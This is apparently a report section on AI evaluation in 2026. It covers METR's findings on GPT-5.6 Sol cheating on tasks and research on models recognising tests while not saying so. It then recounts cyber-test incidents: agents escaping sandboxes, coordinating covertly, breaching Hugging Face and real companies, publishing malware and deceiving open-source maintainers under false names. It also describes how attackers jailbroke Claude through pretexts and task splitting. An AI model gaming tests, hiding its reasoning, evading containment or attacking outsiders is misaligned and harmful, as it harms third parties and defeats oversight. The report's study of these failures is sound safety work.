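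METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate for Sol depended on how it scored the runs with cheating.

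| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of a person's work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. The rule for scoring cheating can make such a difference. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 40 hours, and the agent solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (three of five) if the testers discard the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below 40 hours under the first rule and above 40 hours under the other two.

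Each rule assumes something about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would have failed every task it cheated on, and counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them all. Discarding the runs assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. This last assumption is doubtful, because an agent may cheat mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. But it may also cheat on a task it could have solved, if cheating is quicker. Sol's ability without cheating therefore probably lies somewhere between the lowest and highest estimates, which differ by a factor of at least 24. Even the lowest could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under every rule.

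METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating left it without data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range METR trusts its tasks to measure reliably. The interval for the 11.3-hour estimate leaves out the uncertainty about whether to count cheating as failure, because METR calculated it after deciding to do so. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

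The standard figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A company choosing an agent could reasonably use that figure, since an invoice is still unpaid if the agent only pretended to settle it. The figure is a poor guide to how dangerous the model could be, because breaking into a hidden test also takes skill.

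METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

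METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a future model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it makes a falling rate of cheating very hard to interpret. To distinguish an honest model from one that hides its cheating, evaluators need some idea of whether the model can detect when they are watching.

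### Whether models can tell tests from real work

Evaluation awareness involves three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model can distinguish tests from real work, that its output mentions being tested, and that its behaviour changes as a result. Discussions often conflate these claims, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently.

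Researchers usually measure the ability by showing a model a transcript of an AI system at work and asking whether it comes from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested nine frontier models this way in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

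Newer models are also good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a new set of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest.

Small differences between such scores mean little, because the method affects them. Needham and colleagues chose their questions by how well they worked on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could lower another model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in their study. The source of the real transcripts also affects scores. Every model Li and colleagues examined for this effect, including those from OpenAI and Google, rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least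 test-like. A benchmark that takes most of its real transcripts from Claude models could therefore make any model look better at detecting tests.

Topic is another complication, because a model can tell some of the test transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* from the real ones by the kind of work alone. The test transcripts include many short questions and answers, while the real ones include many coding sessions. Souly and colleagues at UK AISI avoided this problem by matching the tasks. They took records of their own staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had a model summarise the tasks. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment, so that the two sets of transcripts differed in their surroundings but not in the kind of work. When shown a transcript from each set, the best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the test 62% of the time. Most of the others did worse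 than chance.

The models could still recognise the institute's sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was more sensitive than everyday coding. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, to distinguish it from awareness caused by an unconvincing environment. Task-driven awareness distorts a test less if the same task would also arouse suspicion in real use. For example, a payments agent that finds the approval field open might suspect a trap both in the test and in the accounts office, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

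Li and colleagues treat the results of direct questioning as an upper limit on how often a model recognizes tests, since a model that cannot recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The question itself may also suggest to the model that it is being tested.

### How often models mention it

To check whether models notice a test without being asked, evaluators search their written reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. In the institute's sabotage scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. These figures include passing remarks, and the models often raised the possibility but later reasoned as if the situation were real.

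Such remarks can become more common without anyone training a model to make them. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI described an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI's later *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) reports that reasoning about graders and oversight became more common in both kinds of test. Such reasoning also became more common in a scenario where the total length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

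A model can recognise more tests while mentioning them less often. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AISI's results for two Claude models. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests that the model mentioned unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that published only the unprompted share would have reported an improvement.

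Models whose internals researchers can inspect show a similar gap. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six of them with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts the probe scored as most test-like than on the rest. This doesn't show that the models silently recognised all those tests, since the internal signal may not have influenced their answers.

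OpenAI found few remarks of this kind in ordinary work. It confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with its own coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in another sample. A test in which such remarks appear a fifth of the time therefore differs greatly from everyday use in some way that the model has detected.

### Whether it changes what they do

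The most direct evidence comes from telling models that they are being tested. *Value Leakage (2026)*, a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With the note, almost all the models remarked more often on being tested and showed much less bias. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the note caused the difference. But a model's own vague suspicion that it is being tested could have a much weaker effect than an explicit note.

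Researchers can also alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered several models' awareness of tests while giving them harmful requests. In one comparison, steering raised Qwen3's compliance with requests presented as real from 20.1% to 41.8%. They conclude that thoughts about being tested had made the unmodified Qwen3 comply less often.

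This inference has a serious difficulty, because the pattern that a researcher weakens may affect more than one behavior. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified 5,000 neurons, or individual units, whose activity differs most when a model writes that it is being tested. Such remarks appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and holding the neurons at their normal level cut this to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs where the model had made no such remark.

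Feng and colleagues then found that the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from weakening a part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. Someone who weakened these neurons and saw more harmful compliance might conclude that the model behaves well only in tests, when the experiment had partly disabled its ability to refuse. The results for Qwen3 could have the same flaw.

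Other experiments edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often models took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) reports at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right. Editing the text also cannot remove a model's recognition of a test if the model never wrote it down.

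OpenAI's training results are mixed as well. In one scenario, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned about oversight increasingly often during training, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. In another scenario, which tempted the model to falsify a log, o3 reasoned about oversight in 54.9% of runs before its later training and 2.7% in the released version, while its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave its thoughts about oversight unstated.

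Strong evidence shows that models can often tell tests from real work, and that counting their remarks about being tested is an unreliable way to measure how often they do. It also establishes that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can change its behaviour. The size of this effect in a given test is largely unknown, and its direction can vary. Abdelnabi and Salem found that unmodified models carried out harmful tasks far more often when the tasks were hypothetical than when they seemed real. An agent that takes a test for a harmless simulation may therefore behave worse than it would in real work. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also deliberately underperform.

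### Which remedies a deployer can use

Testers can make tests more realistic without access to a model's internals. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 rated the result less test-like than the standard version of their testing software 74% of the time. A company is better placed to do this than an outside institute because it can build tests with its own mailbox, software and supplier records. But it should not simply rewrite a test until the agent stops mentioning tests, because the agent may still suspect one without mentioning it.

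A company can also borrow the method of *Value Leakage* and run the same test with and without a note that it is a test. Suppose the payments agent forges an approval in 20 of 500 runs without the note and in 2 of 500 with it. That difference is too large to be chance, so the company should distrust a clean result from any test that the agent might recognise. If the two rates are the same, the company learns less, because knowing about a test may not change the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the test both times.

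Tests built from real work are harder for a model to recognise because they contain fewer artificial cues. When Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model, it showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. They studied consumer chats but left out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, where tools matter more and the method is therefore weaker. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

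To replay a year-old invoice properly, the company would have to restore its payment system to its state that day, including which bills it had already paid. Otherwise the agent might find that a supplier's "overdue" invoice was settled months ago. Replaying conversations that an earlier model took part in is also a problem. When Li and colleagues used a new model to regenerate up to nine of the last messages in such conversations, the original model still influenced how test-like the conversations were rated. This should be less of a problem with supplier email written by people.

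Reading transcripts is the best protection against shortcuts. A deployer can always inspect what its agent did, such as which invoices it marked as disputed and what evidence it had. A deployer that finds shortcuts can follow METR's example and publish the score under each way of counting them. People should check an AI judge's findings here too, because every flagged run that people reviewed in UK AISI's sabotage tests was a false alarm.

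Transcripts are less useful for detecting evaluation awareness. Some suppliers withhold the model's reasoning or provide only a summary, and even UK AISI could not see GPT-5's reasoning. Searching for the word "test" would also miss many references to evaluation. In OpenAI's experiment, the model began calling whoever might be judging it "watchers" or a "scoreboard", and the researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts by hand.

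Examining a model's internal states could in principle reveal what it does not say, but Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods do not do so reliably. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B not to mention tests in its reasoning, but to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised one. They could therefore see which prompts the model had recognised as tests. They then tried to predict this from the model's internal activity with ten linear probes and two newer families of methods, and none consistently did better than chance.

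This should have been an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues. In one set-up, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers to a well-known set of exam questions, but to only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests, which is less than the 14.8% for real conversations. The experiment is therefore mainly about recognising exam questions, and the methods might do better or worse on a simulated accounts office. Heidari and colleagues had more success, but they were distinguishing collections of test prompts from collections of real ones, which does not require knowing whether the model recognised a particular prompt.

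A company with the necessary specialists could try these methods on an open-weight model that it runs on its own computers. A company that rents a model through the developer's interface cannot examine the model's internal states itself, but it can ask whether the developer has done so, and how the developer confirmed that its method can detect when the model has recognised a test but its output does not mention it.

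## Incidents during testing in 2026

Evaluators try to build tests that an agent cannot tell from real work, but in 2026 some agents mistook real companies' computers for part of a test. Others attacked outsiders despite recognising that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed their cases between 21 July and 4 August.

All the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. The evaluators had asked the agents to break into practice targets and had switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for attacks. A company testing a payments agent would do neither, but the incidents are still evidence from outside any simulation of what agents do when a limit keeps them from completing a task.

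### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that serve its users. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, the benchmark from which OpenAI later built its honeypot test. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. The one route OpenAI had deliberately left open was to a shared internal store, from which the agents could fetch software packages.

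The first problems appeared during training. On 8 May an agent needed online files to complete a spreadsheet but could not access them. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read in the store. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

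OpenAI had two more warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the message board.

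Agents started a new board the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

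The agents that looked for help usually had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with unsolvable tasks probably also worked for longer, and OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning, so the ratio probably overstates the effect of impossibility alone. It is still much stronger evidence than the experiments described earlier that hopeless tasks encourage rule-breaking.

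Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers without solving anything. They did not do so because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool one by altering their targets, the scoring process or the records of their own actions. Some also turned to Hugging Face for clues about how the supposed grader worked.

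The agents got in with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and through flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours, more than 90% joined, although the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the discussion of the report on LessWrong.

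Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's analysts counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to discover OpenAI's connection to the attack on 20 July, nine days after it began. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's lack of awareness among the main findings.

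Accounts of the motive differ. The Decoder says the agents aimed to steal test solutions, and OpenAI describes agents searching for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. If they are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack. In a shorter summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic grader.

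Those conclusions about motive are less certain than the counts. The investigators estimate from a random sample of messages that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity in the period, and that the transcripts record slightly more than 90% of that activity. Most of the transcripts have small gaps. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

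OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour had arisen in training. One commenter on LessWrong wants investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes. The objection is fair, although OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

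### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These six runs make up three of the four incidents mentioned earlier, in which the operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic believed this because it had misunderstood how Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, had set them up.

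Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company. The testers had given a fictional target the same name as a real website. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and took credentials from it. It also accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm in the three incidents.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting a fictional company's computers to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which gave the model credentials that it used to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the last incident, an internal research model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.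 It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems. The 141,006 runs include every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it had a reason to seek it. To estimate the rate, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs in which the internet was open and the practice target was out of reach. That number must be smaller, and could be much smaller.

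The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. None of the affected organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement had noticed anything. An evaluator therefore cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its tests have stayed within their limits.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, in 122 runs with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that went beyond the test, all between 25 and 28 July.

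Most of the incidents came from one line of activity by an agent running Mythos 5. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it began when the agent found an open-source project that it seems to have mistakenly believed was connected with its task. Willison writes that the agent proposed malicious code to the project, invented a second person to endorse the code, and wrote to the maintainers under false names. An outsider warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. SC Media reports that the agent then used its second account to try to discredit the outsider.

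The maintainer rejected the code. Another member of the public was also suspicious but ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. The institute has found no resulting harm. It considers several cases near misses because alert people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agent.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the agents had been at work for up to three days, because the monitoring covered the institute's network in general and nobody was watching the test itself.

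Runs are a better basis for a rate than the 19 actions, because most of the actions are connected. The actions occurred in 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one run, and the other nine runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% limits, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
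| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | At most 6.6% |

The limit in the last row comes from the formula for clean results, 1 − 0.05^(1/44), which gives about 6.6%. The other five models could therefore have a higher rate than the one observed for Sol. The limit applies only to the average of the five. If the institute divided the 44 runs about evenly, each model had around nine, and nine clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 28%. A result of zero is therefore not a good enough reason to choose one of these models.

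The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol looks more substantial, but the runs were not independent. If they had been, and the two models had the same underlying rate, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so only because of this material, the comparison without them would be five runs in 43 against one in 35, and chance would produce a gap that large about 22% of the time.

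OpenAI had the same problem on 19 July, when agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator rights. A company testing a payments agent can contaminate its results in a more ordinary way, by reusing the same mailbox across runs. If an agent in one run files a note that the finance director approves all urgent payments, agents in later runs may find and rely on it.

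### How the cases compare

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Exploit a specified flaw in a practice target | Retrieve a hidden flag in a fictional scenario | Solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network |
| Safeguards disabled | Cyber filters, customers' standard instructions, automatic review of risky actions | Misuse filters and monitoring | Cyber filters |
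| Internet access | Not intended; agents got out through an unknown flaw | Not intended; left open by mistake | Intended |
| What the agent had been told | To use only the specified flaw, or fail | That it was in a simulation without internet access; no limit on where to search | Nothing that ruled out using the open internet or deceiving people |
| Detection | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI made the connection after an internal alert | Review of old transcripts | General network monitoring |
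| Delay | Nine days from the start of the attack | About three months for the earliest incident | Up to three days |
| Harm | Production systems breached; credentials, data and private code taken | Three organisations breached; malicious package ran on 15 systems | None found; several people targeted |

Persistence contributed to all the cases. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, and a phone number to open the account. It tried several ways to get money for a number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that did not require one. OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be highly persistent, and that model accounted for about 95% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. Sol accounted for the rest.

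Training had also rewarded the wrong behavior. OpenAI's investigators found that one agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, had broken into the place where it was stored and copied it. The automatic grader gave the agent full credit. During one of the training runs that produced the internal model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. They also learned to collaborate through improvised channels, apparently because OpenAI had trained them to work together through an official one. These findings fit the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues described earlier, in which a model rewarded for cheating began to misbehave in other ways.

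The evaluators had set up many of the tasks badly. ExploitGym contained unsolved problems, and UK AISI found that in a number of its runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when Claude could not reach its practice target. Checking that each test could be passed honestly would have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

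Missing or false instructions convincingly explain Anthropic's cases and partly explain UK AISI's. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. OpenAI's agents, however, knew the rule, discussed it at length and worked hard to get around it. The rule came with a warning that other methods would fail, which may have encouraged them to hide a breach instead of avoiding one.

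After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the instructions and software that customers receive reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The reduction is encouraging, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together and designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

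Monitoring failed in some way at all three organizations. OpenAI received alerts but misjudged them, Anthropic read its transcripts months late, and UK AISI monitored the wrong thing. Nobody knows how many other tests have gone the same way, because evaluators find such incidents mainly by looking for them. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The cluster of disclosures in July and August is not evidence of a sudden change in behaviour, because the first disclosure prompted the search that led to the second, and the earliest events date from April and May.

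Outside researchers discovered at least one more case in late August, months after it happened. For about six weeks, OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a small German-language programming wiki, to exchange answers and ways of evading detection, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned obscure German wiki message board*. The researchers reconstructed around 18,000 posts. Agents that trade answers are more likely to be in training or a test than working for a customer.

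### Whether the agents thought the targets were real

An agent that attacks a company it believes to be fictional has made a factual mistake, whereas an agent that knows the company is real has disregarded the people its attack will harm. Evaluators would need different remedies for the two cases, but they often cannot tell from the evidence which one occurred.

Anthropic's transcripts contain the clearest evidence, and each model behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but it did not stop in any of the four. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When real machines began to install the package,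 it assumed they were scripted. Only the internal research model drew the right conclusion and acted on it.

This order, from the oldest model to the newest, is consistent with newer models behaving better, but the models had different tasks and there were only three incidents. Anthropic asks for more testing before anyone relies on the pattern.

The models were not at fault for the false information Anthropic had given them. Such exercises also normally include realistic details, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that the company exists. These are good reasons to excuse the first steps of each attack, but they are less persuasive for Mythos 5's long search for a telephone number and an email account. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5's conduct in that search fell short, whatever the model believed.

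UK AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. The agent planned to delay the false endorsement by a few minutes so that it would look independent, which suggests that the agent expected a person to judge the endorsement. But an agent playing a part in a simulation might do the same, because it would also have to convince simulated people.

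The evidence is clearer for the Hugging Face agents. They searched a well-known company's systems because they expected to find information about a test running elsewhere, a plan that makes sense only if the company was not part of the test. However, all these judgements depend on the models' written reasoning, which does not always include what they have recognised.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

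Journalists quickly settled on the word "rogue" for these events, as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Several engineers think the word excuses the organisations involved. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when UK AISI had connected them to the internet and turned off the filters. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the Hugging Face attack more a story about containment than about an attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (2026), he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure, arguing that familiar security measures still decide the outcome. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

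These critics are right that the evaluators asked for attacks, removed protections and, in most cases, left a way out. "Rogue" also suggests a machine with its own agenda, and Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal in the incidents it reported. UK AISI likewise concludes that its agents were trying to complete the task. A deployer who hears that an agent went rogue may look for a defect in the model and fail to check who gave it access.

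But the failures of containment explain only how the agents reached outsiders, not why they attacked them. In some of UK AISI's runs, the agent crossed its limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so an impossible task cannot be the whole explanation. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had recognised that it was wrong. Agents also responded differently to similar failures of containment. Anthropic's research model stopped when it understood where it was, while Opus 4.7 continued, and a few of OpenAI's agents stayed out of an attack that hundreds of others joined. Better engineering would have protected the victims in every case, but the agents' behaviour also affected what happened.

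Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence from a few tests. The claim about security controls is better supported, because OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, and evaluators cannot fix such flaws in advance.

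The terms introduced at the start of the report are more useful in this dispute than "rogue", because an action can be uninstructed regardless of what the agent believed or how careless the operator was. Under the agencies' definition, most of these events would count as control incidents. Anthropic's are the hardest to classify because it prompted Claude to break into a target and set no limit on where to look, so a lawyer could argue that the operator had instructed the attack by mistake.

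### Realistic tests and sealed tests

UK AISI would probably not have discovered this behaviour in a sealed test, where the agent would have had no maintainer to pressure. But the people it wrote to had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to avoid this. Suppose an agent attacks an outsider in a share p of open runs. By the rule of three, evaluators need about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. The expected number of attacks in those runs is

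p × 3/p = 3

The evaluators need 300 runs if the rate is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%, and should expect three attacks in either case. An open test with enough runs to find the behaviour will therefore usually result in harm to someone, or at least an attempt at it, however rare the behaviour is.

Evaluators can reduce that expected number to just under one by watching each run and stopping the whole test at the first attack. This works only if they run the agents one at a time or can stop the others quickly. UK AISI had 10 affected runs before it stopped. To reduce the number of completed attacks further, evaluators must block an action before it leaves the test environment. The institute is now building monitoring that can do this, and finer controls on which parts of the internet its agents can reach.

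Sealing the test environment has its own risks. OpenAI's agents got out through the one service they were allowed to use, and Anthropic's environments were open when everyone thought they were closed. A leak is also more dangerous if the evaluators have told the agent that nothing around it is real. Telling the agent exactly what is in scope would help, but the test would then measure whether the agent obeys an explicit rule. Deployers also need to know what it does when nobody has thought to write one.

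A simulated internet avoids some of these problems. UK AISI's September tests of GPT-6 Astra used one and endangered nobody, but the result is open to doubt because Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation. An AI model playing a project's maintainer may also be easier or harder to deceive than a real maintainer. Designers can also simulate only the outsiders they think of, and nobody at the institute had expected an agent to choose an unrelated software project and attack its maintainers.

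A company faces a smaller version of the same choice when it tests its payments agent on last year's invoices, which carry real suppliers' addresses. If outgoing mail still works, an agent trying to clear a disputed bill could write to a real supplier about a payment that exists only in the test. If the company blocks all outgoing mail, it will not see what the agent would have written after the first reply. It can instead redirect every message to mailboxes it controls, where its own staff answer as the suppliers. This takes more work, and the agent may notice that the replies are odd, but the company can see how the agent treats people without involving anyone who has not agreed to it.

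## What has been seen in ordinary use

In the test incidents of 2026, evaluators had switched off filters that stay on for customers. Evidence from ordinary use helps show whether malicious actors and agents still cause harm when safeguards are on and the work is real. Most of it comes from developers, who can search their customers' accounts, and from users who post screenshots when something goes wrong.

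### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

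The attackers got past Claude's safety training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences, and by using software to split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. The software gave these tasks to separate instances of Claude without the context that would have revealed their larger purpose. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords and selecting the data to take. Claude did most of the work in between, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

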